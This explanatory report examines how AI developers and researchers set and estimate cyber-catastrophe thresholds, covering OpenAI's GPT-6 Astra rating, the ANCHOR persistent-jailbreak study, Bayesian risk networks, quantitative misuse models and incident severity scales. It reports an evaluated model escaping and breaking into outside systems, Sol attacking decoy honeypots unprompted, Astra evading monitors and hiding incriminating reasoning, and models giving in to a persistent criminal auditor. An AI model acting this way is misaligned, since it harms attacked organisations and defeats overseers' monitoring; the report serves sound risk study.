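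Some of the delay was instead due to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. After it, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.) OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted it ten days later.

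On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities. But the company worried that information about the test had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. All of them were in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol and also found and used two zero-days. The takeovers of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system came from expert-led tests.

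Fitting this evidence to the policy's wording takes some judgement. One route to Critical requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the published examples concern browsers and an operating system. These don't obviously amount to "many", and a browser isn't critical in the way a power station's controls are. OpenAI's plain-language summary refers to "many well-protected systems" and omits the word "critical". The company may have further evidence that it can't publish without revealing unpatched flaws. But Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On the public evidence alone, a cautious evaluator might have stayed with "cannot rule out".

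OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company can release a model rated Critical if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It based that judgment partly on a test using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack a system without being asked to. It gave them the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and set up honeypots, decoy systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

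Other results were less reassuring. Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. On 9 September, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

OpenAI had meanwhile promised to "evolve" the framework so that it covered training and deployment together. eWeek described the planned change as a rewrite of the whole rulebook, which is more than OpenAI had announced. The Hugging Face break-in had shown that a model could do damage during a test, long before release and without a Critical rating. Sol, one of the models involved, was rated High. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the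 company had underestimated its capabilities.

On 28 September the company was still working on it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each run would have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organizes the company's safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to release. This addresses the gap the break-in exposed but doesn't define "many" or "critical systems" more precisely.

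### What "cannot rule out" establishes

According to OpenAI's compliance document, some tests can help show that a model has not reached a capability level, but passing them does not prove that it has. OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, meaning that its evidence was not good enough to place Astra below that threshold.

The probability could still have been fairly low. Suppose that every Critical model passes a certain test, and so do 30% of less capable models. If experts gave a new model a 10% chance of being Critical before the test, a pass would raise that to about 27%:

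0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.27

The company could not rule out Critical, but the model would still probably be below it. (OpenAI published no such probability for Astra.)

Acting on the doubt can still make sense because the two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If OpenAI wrongly treats a model as Critical, it loses some weeks of work and frustrates some legitimate users, but if it wrongly treats a Critical model as High, it may develop that model without safeguards strong enough to contain it. OpenAI has therefore treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not show otherwise. In Astra's case, 25 days passed between the announcement of the doubt and the firmer finding.

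This rule becomes less informative as models improve. Once a model scores 100% on a test, developers can't use that test to tell it apart from a much better one, and every later model will probably pass too. Unless developers keep building harder tests, they will be unable to rule out Critical for any new model, mainly because their tests are out of date.

A model that scores low on a one-time test may do better with different tools or more attempts, so OpenAI treats one-time test results as a lower bound on what a model could do in real use. The August and September findings described Astra's skill but didn't estimate how likely anyone was to cause a disaster with it.

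### Scoring agents for catastrophe

Song and Qi (2026) tried to measure catastrophic potential more directly in *ANCHOR*, by scoring what agents produce when a user persistently asks for help with a crime. They started from 5,770 opinions in US court cases. AI models picked out crimes in which a computer would have helped, turned them into neutrally worded tasks, and checked that the tasks were still illegal, which left 836 tasks.

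Song and Qi then trained an "auditor" model on examples of manipulative and callous behaviour so that it could play a determined criminal. When an agent refused, the auditor changed its approach and tried again. They used this full method to test eight models on 30 tasks each, for a total of 240 runs.

All eight models eventually complied with the auditor. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused every task when asked directly, but complied after an average of about 20 turns with the auditor. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each run from 0 to 100 for the scale of harm the agent's work could enable. For the three closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash), 78 to 83% of runs scored above 70. Song and Qi interpret scores in this range as a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

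That interpretation goes further than the experiment supports. Nobody was harmed in the runs, and another AI model simulated the email, databases and other services that the agents used. Song and Qi also told the judge to rate the potential impact as if someone had successfully deployed the agent's work and kept it running. The score is an AI model's estimate of how bad things would be if the criminal's plan worked. It doesn't account for the chance that the plan would fail, so a plan for fraud could score high even if every bank would block it.

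The scores are also hard to convert into dollar losses. The judge's instructions equate a score of 100 with losses of hundreds of millions of dollars or thousands of deaths. Elsewhere, the paper associates scores of only 40 to 55 with losses from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. If the instructions are right, a run that scored 100 for financial loss might not reach SB 53's $1 billion floor.

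The setting had a large effect on the scores. When the auditor added realistic office files and applications, Claude Haiku 4.5's average catastrophe score rose from 66 to 84, even though its average score for helping with the requested crime fell from 99 to 88. The tasks came from across the federal criminal code, so the results don't measure cyberattacks in particular.

ANCHOR is more convincing as evidence about refusals. A capability test shows what a model can do, and a single harmful request shows whether it refuses once, but a criminal can keep asking. If a model refused each attempt with a probability of 91.5%, Astra's rate in OpenAI's jailbreak test, the chance that it would give in at least once in 20 independent attempts would be

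1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI chose difficult prompts for its test. OpenAI also has separate systems that detect misuse, including some that monitor across conversations. Repeated attempts give these systems more chances to catch an attacker. Astra is also much newer than the models in ANCHOR and may resist repeated attempts better. Still, a high refusal rate on single requests is weak evidence that a model will resist a persistent attacker.

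### From a skilled model to a disaster

A skilled model causes harm only if someone can use it for an attack or it attacks on its own. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. If someone stole the model, or another developer released an equally skilled one for anyone to download, many more people could use those abilities, but the capability rating would stay the same. Meta's framework partly accounts for this by assessing a model in the setting where the company plans to release it.

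Intent can also change which of two models is more dangerous, and a single capability level can't reflect that. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, so it's more dangerous by capability. But in the honeypot tests, Sol often tried to attack systems outside its task, and Astra never did. Sol might therefore be more dangerous when nobody wants an attack, and Astra when a criminal has full access.

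The damage from a cyberattack depends on the target. Taking over a fully updated browser requires great skill, but the number of deaths depends on what the attacker does next. Switching off an old records server in a hospital might require much less skill and kill more people.

Safeguards and defenders can interrupt an attack after it has begun. A monitor might stop the agent after its first unauthorised action, or the hospitals' software supplier might notice the break-in at one site and disconnect the other eleven. In both cases the model would be as capable as before, but eleven hospitals would stay open.

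Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, criticise developers' thresholds for lacking threat models that specify the attacker, the target and how the attack would lead to harm. They propose linking these steps with Bayesian networks. OpenAI has threat models, which an internal safety group approves. But its published explanation of the danger at the Critical level is only a few lines long. It mentions attacks on military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure but doesn't explain how any of them would kill thousands of people. Meta publishes outlines of its scenarios but withholds the detailed steps while it works out how to balance openness against security.

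Developers can reasonably reply, as the Frontier Model Forum does, that capability is easier to measure reliably than risk. A company that waited for a trustworthy estimate of risk might not act until after the first disaster.

This is a good reason to let capability trigger safeguards, but a company should still explain which disaster the safeguards are meant to prevent. For the twelve hospitals, a useful threat model would specify which shared system the agent attacks, how soon staff could disconnect it, and how long the wards could work from paper records. The hospitals could measure both times with a drill.

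## Estimating how likely a catastrophe is

A drill can show how long hospitals would cope with an attack, but not how likely the attack is. Setting a limit in terms of risk requires an estimate of that probability too, and researchers have only begun to estimate it.

### What a full risk threshold would state

A full risk threshold would give a harm floor, a period of time, and the highest acceptable probability of harm above the floor in that period. It would also separate out the part of the probability that AI adds. For example, a regulator might decide that AI may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does over $1 billion in damage. The added part is

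yearly chance with AI − yearly chance without AI

If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 3% with AI and would have been 2% without it, AI adds one percentage point. A developer could truthfully call this a one-point rise, a 50% rise or a third of the total risk, so the threshold has to specify the measure. It also has to specify whether it covers one developer's AI or every developer's, because twenty developers that each add 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance together add about two.

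Jackson and colleagues found that developers' cyber thresholds generally contain no probabilities, though a few contain other numbers. Magic, which develops coding models, sets its threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's policy proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped the figure. xAI's framework defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such an event can be.

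The EU's Code of Practice doesn't supply a method either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the Code gives high-level examples of risk estimates, but developers lack specific guidance on how to present uncertainty or the many possible routes to harm.

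The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by breaking it into smaller events, such as a pump that fails to start, and combining their probabilities. This method works for a reactor because engineers can list most of its parts and the ways they fail. Nobody has such a list for an AI agent that can try almost anything on almost any network.

### The Berkeley proposal

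In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley proposed using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, called nodes, with a probability for each state a node can be in. One node might be the quality of the malware that a model writes, with the states "poor", "competent" and "expert", whose probabilities must add up to 100%. An arrow from one node to another means the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second.

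To build a network, researchers would split a threshold into its elements and each element into measurable variables. They would draw the arrows using data or experts' knowledge of how attacks unfold. Nodes with no incoming arrows need only starting probabilities. Every other node needs a table with a row for each combination of states that could affect it, so a node that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 rows. The size of these tables is one reason Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be small.

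Software then calculates the probabilities for the whole network, including a final node whose values might range from "low" to "intolerable". When a new test result or incident report arrives, researchers enter it at the relevant node and the software updates the probabilities at the others.

Where data are scarce, experts' estimates can count as if they were a small set of observations. Suppose experts think that 20% of AI-written scam emails would fool their targets, and researchers give this judgement the weight of ten emails. In a trial of 40 emails, 16 then succeed. The combined estimate is

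(2 + 16) ÷ (10 + 40) = 36%

If the researchers had given the experts as much weight as 200 emails, the estimate would have been 23%. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on the choice of weight, which is a judgement.

Test results are harder to use. Hacking challenges can inform a node for technical skill, simulated networks can inform one for sustained work without help, and attempts to get round a model's refusals can inform one for access. But tests usually cover narrow skills, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning a test score into a probability of success against a real organisation.

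Their case study is phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to reveal information or open something harmful. They divide AI's effect into more realistic messages, better targeting, more automation and greater volume, and look for evidence on each. In one experiment they cite, an automated system researched its targets and got 54% of them to click, about as many as human experts did and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. The same study found that an AI model could detect 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. Unlike a test of attacking skill alone, a network can include both findings.

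The example network ends when an employee opens a malicious email. To cause a catastrophe, the attacker would still have to get into the company's systems, reach something important and do damage there. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and related impersonation in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or roughly $360 per complaint. The paper doesn't calculate the probability of even the opened email. Its starting threshold concerns attackers' methods outpacing defences and doesn't mention deaths or financial losses.

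A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops. It can show that better filters reduce successful attacks, but not that successful attacks also lead companies to buy better filters, which then lead attackers to change their methods. Researchers can add extensions that allow loops, but they then have to estimate more numbers.

### A small network with invented numbers

Suppose a network has three yes-or-no nodes: whether a new model can break into a major software supplier without help, whether anyone attempts such an attack this year, and whether the attack causes a loss of more than $1 billion. Suppose also that a model without this ability makes no difference to attackers, so the right-hand column below also describes a world without the model.

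| | Model has the ability | Model lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' probability for this column | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that someone attempts the attack | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that an attempt causes the loss | 10% | 2% |
| Yearly chance of the loss | 2% | 0.1% |

The bottom row multiplies the two chances above it. The overall yearly chance is

0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 0.1% = 0.67%

The chance without the model is 0.1%, so the model adds 0.57 percentage points. The model would narrowly fail a rule that capped the increase at 0.5 percentage points.

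The least certain input is probably the 10% chance that an attempt by a capable model leads to the loss, because it depends on how quickly the supplier's customers could disconnect. If one expert put it at 2% and another at 30%, the overall results would be 0.19% and 1.87%. The model would pass easily on the first estimate and fail badly on the second, even though both experts agree about what it can do.

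New evidence about the model also changes the result. If the experts raised their probability that the model has the ability from 30% to 80% after a harder test, the yearly chance of the loss would rise to 1.6%. They can also use the network to reason from the loss back to the model's ability. If the loss occurred before anyone had established what the model could do, the probability that it had the ability would rise from 30% to about 90%.

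### Nine scenarios of misuse

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives numerical estimates for nine kinds of attack. It is probably the most developed model of AI-enabled cyber risk so far. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, a research organisation.

The scenarios run from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In between are data theft, the sale of access to victims' networks, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. For each one, the model calculates

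yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to divide the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, and assume that the attack fails if any necessary step fails. Small improvements at each step can therefore greatly raise the overall chance of success. An attack with six steps, each with a 70% chance of success, succeeds 12% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 80%, the attack succeeds 26% of the time.

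Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers got no real benefit from AI, using data mostly from before criminals widely adopted it. To estimate how far AI would change each factor, they measured AI's ability with two sets of tests, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real vulnerabilities). They asked experts what an attacker could do with a model that solved puzzles up to a given difficulty.

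Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited to one study agreed to take part. They estimated the factors for ransomware against small companies, giving a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then estimated again. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty, and the work could take weeks or months. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early models have to depend on experts in this way because so many AI risks have no precedent.

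For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from all the estimates to produce a range of possible yearly losses for each scenario.

The best AI of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. AI good enough to solve every test raised it significantly further. The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought current AI tools would hinder these attacks. Small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large overall fall. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original experts, which lowered the averages, so the fall may be an artefact.

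No single factor explained most of the increase in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, which is surprising if cheap attempts are the chief danger. The simulated experts' responses suggested that the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure would hold attackers back. These are real limits, but responses generated by a model are weak evidence of how criminals will behave.

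The eight simulated scenarios probably understate the risk. In the one scenario that humans also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated estimate. But the human estimates also have problems. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

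The results are also becoming outdated. For sabotage of large infrastructure, the simulated experts assumed that AI couldn't yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, which no longer holds given GPT-6 Astra's zero-days. By July 2026 the best models could solve about 93% of Cybench, so on that test they had nearly reached the level that was hypothetical in 2025.

For autonomous agents, the more important gap is that the calculation starts with the number of human attackers, so it leaves out agents that attack without being asked, as OpenAI's did when it broke into the Medicare portal. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to the model's abilities, and they measure only economic harm. They advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

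Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar formula to compare companies' thresholds. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and calculate that public access to a model as skilled as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. To bring that added cost below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them.

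The researchers say that these results, apart from the $500 billion, rest mainly on their own assumptions. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing and basic malware, where defenders' AI may help most. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of that share, the total added harm would fall to $30.7 billion.

Even a perfect estimate of this kind wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe, because the same yearly average could come from millions of small thefts or from one enormous attack in a century. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their $1 billion figure is a yearly total, while SB 53's applies to a single incident, and that most of the harm they count comes from small events. They propose requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack, which is a capability threshold and doesn't depend on the dollar figure.

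### When a few losses dominate

To get from an average to a catastrophe, a model needs to describe how losses vary in size. Statisticians often use a power law for this:

P(loss > x) = (x/m)⁻ᵃ

Here m is the smallest loss the formula covers, and x is any larger amount. The tail index, a, determines how fast losses become rarer as they get bigger. A low value gives a heavy tail, in which enormous losses are not much rarer than large ones.

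Raising the harm floor from $1 billion to $100 billion divides the frequency by 100ᵃ, which is about 25 if a is 0.7 and 1,000 if a is 1.5. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion happens once every two years on average.

| Loss greater than | a = 0.7 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Every 2 years | Every 2 years | Every 2 years |
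| $10 billion | Every 10 years | Every 20 years | Every 63 years |
| $100 billion | Every 50 years | Every 200 years | Every 2,000 years |

Three analysts could agree on how likely billion-dollar attacks are and still disagree by a factor of 40 about the largest ones. Whether the floor for a catastrophe should be high or low depends partly on a, the exponent that sets how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. A company that prepares only for losses above $200 billion is preparing for something 41 times rarer than a billion-dollar loss if a is 0.7, and about 2,800 times rarer if a is 1.5.

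When a is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average loss. Real losses can't be infinite, because there is only so much to destroy. In practice, the average never settles down as more data come in, because sooner or later one new loss outweighs much of what came before. The estimate also depends on where the analyst sets the upper limit. With a at 0.7 and a smallest loss of $1 million, the average is about $208 million if every loss above $1 trillion is counted as $1 trillion. Raising that limit to $10 trillion doubles the average to $417 million, although no loss that large has ever occurred.

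Published estimates of the tail index, *a*, are low for cyber losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, reports values between 0.6 and 0.7 from Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020). It gives a range of 0.7 to 1.2 for eight categories of banks' operational losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examines financial losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2020. It uses the Hill estimator, which calculates *a* from how far the largest losses exceed a cut-off, and finds values generally below 1, regardless of business sector or type of risk. It concludes that such heavy tails could make cyber risk uninsurable.

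These estimates are good evidence that a few losses dominate the total, but much weaker evidence about a $100 billion attack, because the formula has to extend far beyond most of the losses it was fitted to. If a database lists each company separately, the tail also looks lighter than it is, because an attack that costs 2,000 companies $1 million each appears as 2,000 modest losses instead of one loss of $2 billion. Tails may differ between types of attack. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) compares them using the tail index.

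Heavy tails cause particular trouble for models that rely on expert judgement. If one successful attack in 10,000 costs $1 billion, it adds $100,000 to the average damage per successful attack. An expert who estimates the average has to allow for that attack, and few people have an intuition about events that rare. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling the extreme losses separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given level of harm, which is the figure needed to apply a risk threshold.

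### What the multiplication leaves out

Suppose that criminals hold 1,000 companies to ransom each year, and that 5,000 companies have defences weak enough to make them worth attacking. AI then doubles the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, and the chance that each attempt succeeds. Multiplying these factors gives 8,000 successful attacks a year, more than the number of weakly defended companies. Long before that point, attackers would be running out of easy targets, companies would be spending more on security, and the police and government would probably have stepped in.

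Adaptation can also increase the damage. If attacks become very profitable, more people will carry them out, so the number of attackers depends on the chance of success and the size of the ransoms. A formula that estimates each factor separately misses this dependence too. Critics of the method therefore prefer to show experts everything known about a model and ask them directly how much damage it will do, because experts can account for these reactions in a single answer.

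Supporters of the method reply that narrow questions are easier to answer well. An expert may have some idea how often attackers manage to move from one machine to another, but little idea how much total damage there will be next year. Separate estimates also show which factor people disagree about and which defence would help most. A single total can hide such disagreement, because two experts who give the same figure may be imagining different attacks. Murray and colleagues say they held defences fixed because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and that others could extend the models to include defences.

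The reply is a good argument for asking the narrow questions, but not for multiplying the answers and trusting the result. Experts who agree on every step may still disagree about the total, and the formula then hides that disagreement instead of settling it. Asking experts to estimate both the steps and the total, and investigating any large gap, would take more work but would reveal when the formula had left out something important.

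A related problem is that the factors tend to rise together. A model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each of six steps, or weak, with a 30% chance at each. The average chance per step is 60%, and multiplying six of those gives 5%. But a strong model would complete all six steps 53% of the time and a weak one almost never, so the correct estimate is about 27%. Murray and colleagues reduce this error by tying the estimates to test scores, though two scores can't capture everything the steps have in common.

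Modelling every connection between factors would require many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop report that five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45, and experts would have to estimate how closely each pair moves together. If those estimates were poor, the more realistic model could be less accurate than the simple one. Participants leaned towards using several imperfect models. Two models might give different figures for yearly damage but both show that faster patching prevents more of it than staff training, which would be enough to decide where to spend the money.

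### Why past losses may mislead

Records of past losses show which attacks were worth making at past prices. When an attempt cost $30,000, dental practices that would pay $8,000 hardly ever appeared in the data, so an analyst could easily conclude that they were safe. Those records reveal very little about the practices' risk once an agent can make the attempt for $50.

Cheaper attacks can also make very large losses look less likely without reducing their number. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year and one of them causes more than $1 billion in losses. If agents add 9,000 small thefts, the share of attacks above $1 billion falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the average loss falls too, but there is still one attack of that size a year. A risk estimate has to combine the share of attacks that are very large with the total number of attacks, because agents could change either.

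If agents make it easier to attack many organisations at once, the largest losses will become more frequent, and a tail index based on losses from 2008 to 2020 will be out of date. Past losses could instead overstate the risk if defenders use agents to repair old systems that nobody had time to fix before. It isn't yet clear which effect will be larger, and we can't find out from the old data.

Records of cyberattacks are poor. Many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and attackers rarely publish their failures, so nobody knows how many attacks fail for each one that succeeds. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totalled $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as their starting figure. Part of the gap exists because the larger figure is worldwide and includes spending on defence.

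The risk that AI adds is getting harder to measure. Databases of vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI helped to find or exploit them. As criminals come to use AI routinely, researchers will have fewer attacks made without it for comparison. The workshop report suggests that researchers may eventually have to recruit people for controlled experiments in which only some use AI. Such experiments could measure AI's effect on skill, but not how many more people would turn to crime because of it.

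A period without a catastrophe cannot confirm a low estimate. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 50 each year, there would still be a 67% chance of having none in twenty years. A regulator with a yearly limit of 1 in 1,000 could therefore see no catastrophe in that time even though the real risk was twenty times that limit. Twenty years is also too long to wait for evidence, because the agents change every few months.

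Researchers can check some parts of a model much sooner. The PHP flaws drew millions of attempted attacks within about a day, enough to test a forecast of how often such attempts succeed. Testing a forecast of how often a break-in at one supplier spreads to its customers would take longer, perhaps several years of good incident reports.

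## Where a severe incident becomes a catastrophe

Incident reports can test a forecast only if their writers grade similar events the same way. Several organisations have scales for grading cyberattacks or AI incidents, but the scales differ so much that the same event can rank at the top of one and near the bottom of another.

### What the top grades require

| Scale | Top grade | What reaches it | Must harm have happened? |
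|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber incident severity schema | Level 5, "Emergency" | An imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the national government's security or American lives | No |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Category 1, "National cyber emergency" | Sustained disruption of essential services, or an effect on national security, that leads to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life | Yes |
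| UK Cyber Monitoring Centre | Category 5 | Over £5 billion in losses across more than 136,000 organisations is enough | Yes |
| OECD | "AI disaster" | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope | Yes |

The US scale runs from 0 to 5. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, treats anything at Level 3 or above as a "significant cyber incident". The levels combine severity with likelihood. A Level 1 incident is "unlikely" to affect public health or the economy, a Level 2 incident "may" affect them, and Level 3 and 4 incidents are "likely" to. At Level 5 the threat is imminent, but nobody has to have been hurt. If an agent reached the controls of a national grid and engineers cut it off before it did any harm, officials could reasonably have declared Level 5 while it was still connected.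 That suits a scale officials use to decide how urgently to respond and how senior the people in charge should be.

The plan also matches Level 5 to the worst level of physical disaster, which requires help that no level of government can supply. But the definition of Level 5 doesn't include that requirement.

Britain's Category 1 is for attacks that have already done harm. Read literally, the definition reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* could include an attack that killed one person, if it also disrupted an essential service for long enough. The security firm IRM (2018) says WannaCry, a worm that closed several hospitals in 2017, was only Category 2 because nobody died. New Zealand's NCSC, which has a similar scale, gave its second-highest grade to a 2021 ransomware attack on a district health board.

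The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, grades events from 1 to 5 by economic impact. It counts the organisations that lost at least £1,000 and adds up their losses, including lost business and ransoms but not regulatory fines, according to IT Brew (2025). A total loss of £5 billion across 136,000 organisations would average about £37,000 each.

Deaths don't affect that grade. Computer Weekly reported that the Centre put the attack on Synnovis, which delayed medical procedures and caused blood shortages, in Category 2 because it judged the cost to be between £100 million and £1 billion. Grading is also slow. Four to six people spent over a month analysing the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover before an expert panel settled the grade, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* (2026).

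The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the only one of these scales designed for AI. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) calls an event an AI incident if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a serious AI incident if, for example, somebody dies. It adapts its definition of "AI disaster" from those used by the United Nations and the Red Cross. A disaster only has to be something that "may test" a community's capacity to cope, so the standard could be as low as the strain a heavy snowfall puts on a small town.

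The imagined attack on twelve hospitals, with forty deaths, $700 million in losses and nine days of disruption, would get very different grades. In the United States it could be Level 5 while patients were in danger. In Britain it would probably be Category 1. The Cyber Monitoring Centre would probably put it in Category 2, because $700 million is a little over £500 million and few organisations were hit. Under the OECD's terms it is certainly a serious AI incident and probably a disaster for the region.

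### When the helpers need help

Disaster researchers draw the line differently, based on what happens to the people who would normally help. E. L. Quarantelli, founding director of the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, explains the distinction in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an SSRC essay on Hurricane Katrina.

In a disaster, part of a community suffers and the rest can help. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake destroyed less than 2% of the city's housing, and people who lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives. Hurricane Hugo was a catastrophe on St Croix, where it destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes and left almost nobody to move in with. A catastrophe also puts fire stations and clinics out of action, leaves local officials unable to do their jobs and stops most everyday activities at once. Neighbouring towns can't send help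 because they need it too.

Quarantelli lists two further differences, in news coverage and in national politics. These are poor tests for a cyberattack, since a minor hack of a famous company can get plenty of attention from both the press and national politicians. Quarantelli leaves open whether deliberate attacks can be catastrophes in this sense.

A cyberattack would rarely meet the first condition, because it usually leaves buildings standing. A hospital without computers still has beds, nurses and drugs. But an attack can stop neighbours from helping. Unlike a flood, a flaw in shared software can affect hospitals that are far apart. In the hospital example, ambulances drove an hour further to a working emergency department. If the second hospital had bought its records software from the same supplier, it might have been down as well.

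The helpers also include the specialists who use networks to restore computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that rogue agents could take over the internet. Whether or not this is likely, it would come close to a catastrophe in Quarantelli's sense, because defenders use the internet to distribute repairs and warn one another.

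### The largest losses so far

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) counts 24 "cyber catastrophes" since 1998, each of which cost more than $800 million in 2025 dollars and had a significant number of victims. It uses "catastrophe" in the insurance sense of a widespread event that affects the market. By that standard, the United States has about 70 property catastrophes a year, most of them fairly small.

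| Event | Estimate chosen | In 2025 dollars | Published estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | $13 billion | $3 billion to $57 billion |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | $5.2 billion | One figure, repeated |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion | One source |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $1 billion to $5.4 billion |

The $10 billion figure for NotPetya, a destructive worm that reached at least 65 countries, came from the White House. The figure for Change Healthcare, which handles payments from American insurers to hospitals and pharmacies, is an April 2024 estimate of what the attack would cost its owner, UnitedHealth, that year, so it leaves out what hospitals and pharmacies lost while they waited for their money. CrowdStrike, a security company, caused its outage by accident when it released a faulty update that crashed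 Windows computers around the world. Two firms that model cyber losses disagreed about the cost of the outage, and Johansmeyer chose the lower estimate because the higher one conflicted with insurers' figures.

The 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998 cost about $350 billion in total, in 2025 dollars. Natural disasters cost nearly as much in 2024 alone, at $320 billion, according to the article. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026), a set of slides, gives $635.8 billion for the same year, almost twice the cyber total.

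Cyber losses on this list have also fallen. Events from 1998 to 2004 account for 82% of the total, and no event since 2009 has reached the list's average of $14.8 billion. Johansmeyer, who considers an extreme event much less likely than people fear, suggests that better security explains the fall, but says that finding the cause would take serious research.

Johansmeyer acknowledges that the data are poor. The estimates for eight of the events come only from Mi2g, a firm that critics accused of spreading fear, and other figures come from popular lists of the worst computer viruses. If these figures are too high, the true total is even smaller compared with natural disasters, which strengthens Johansmeyer's argument.

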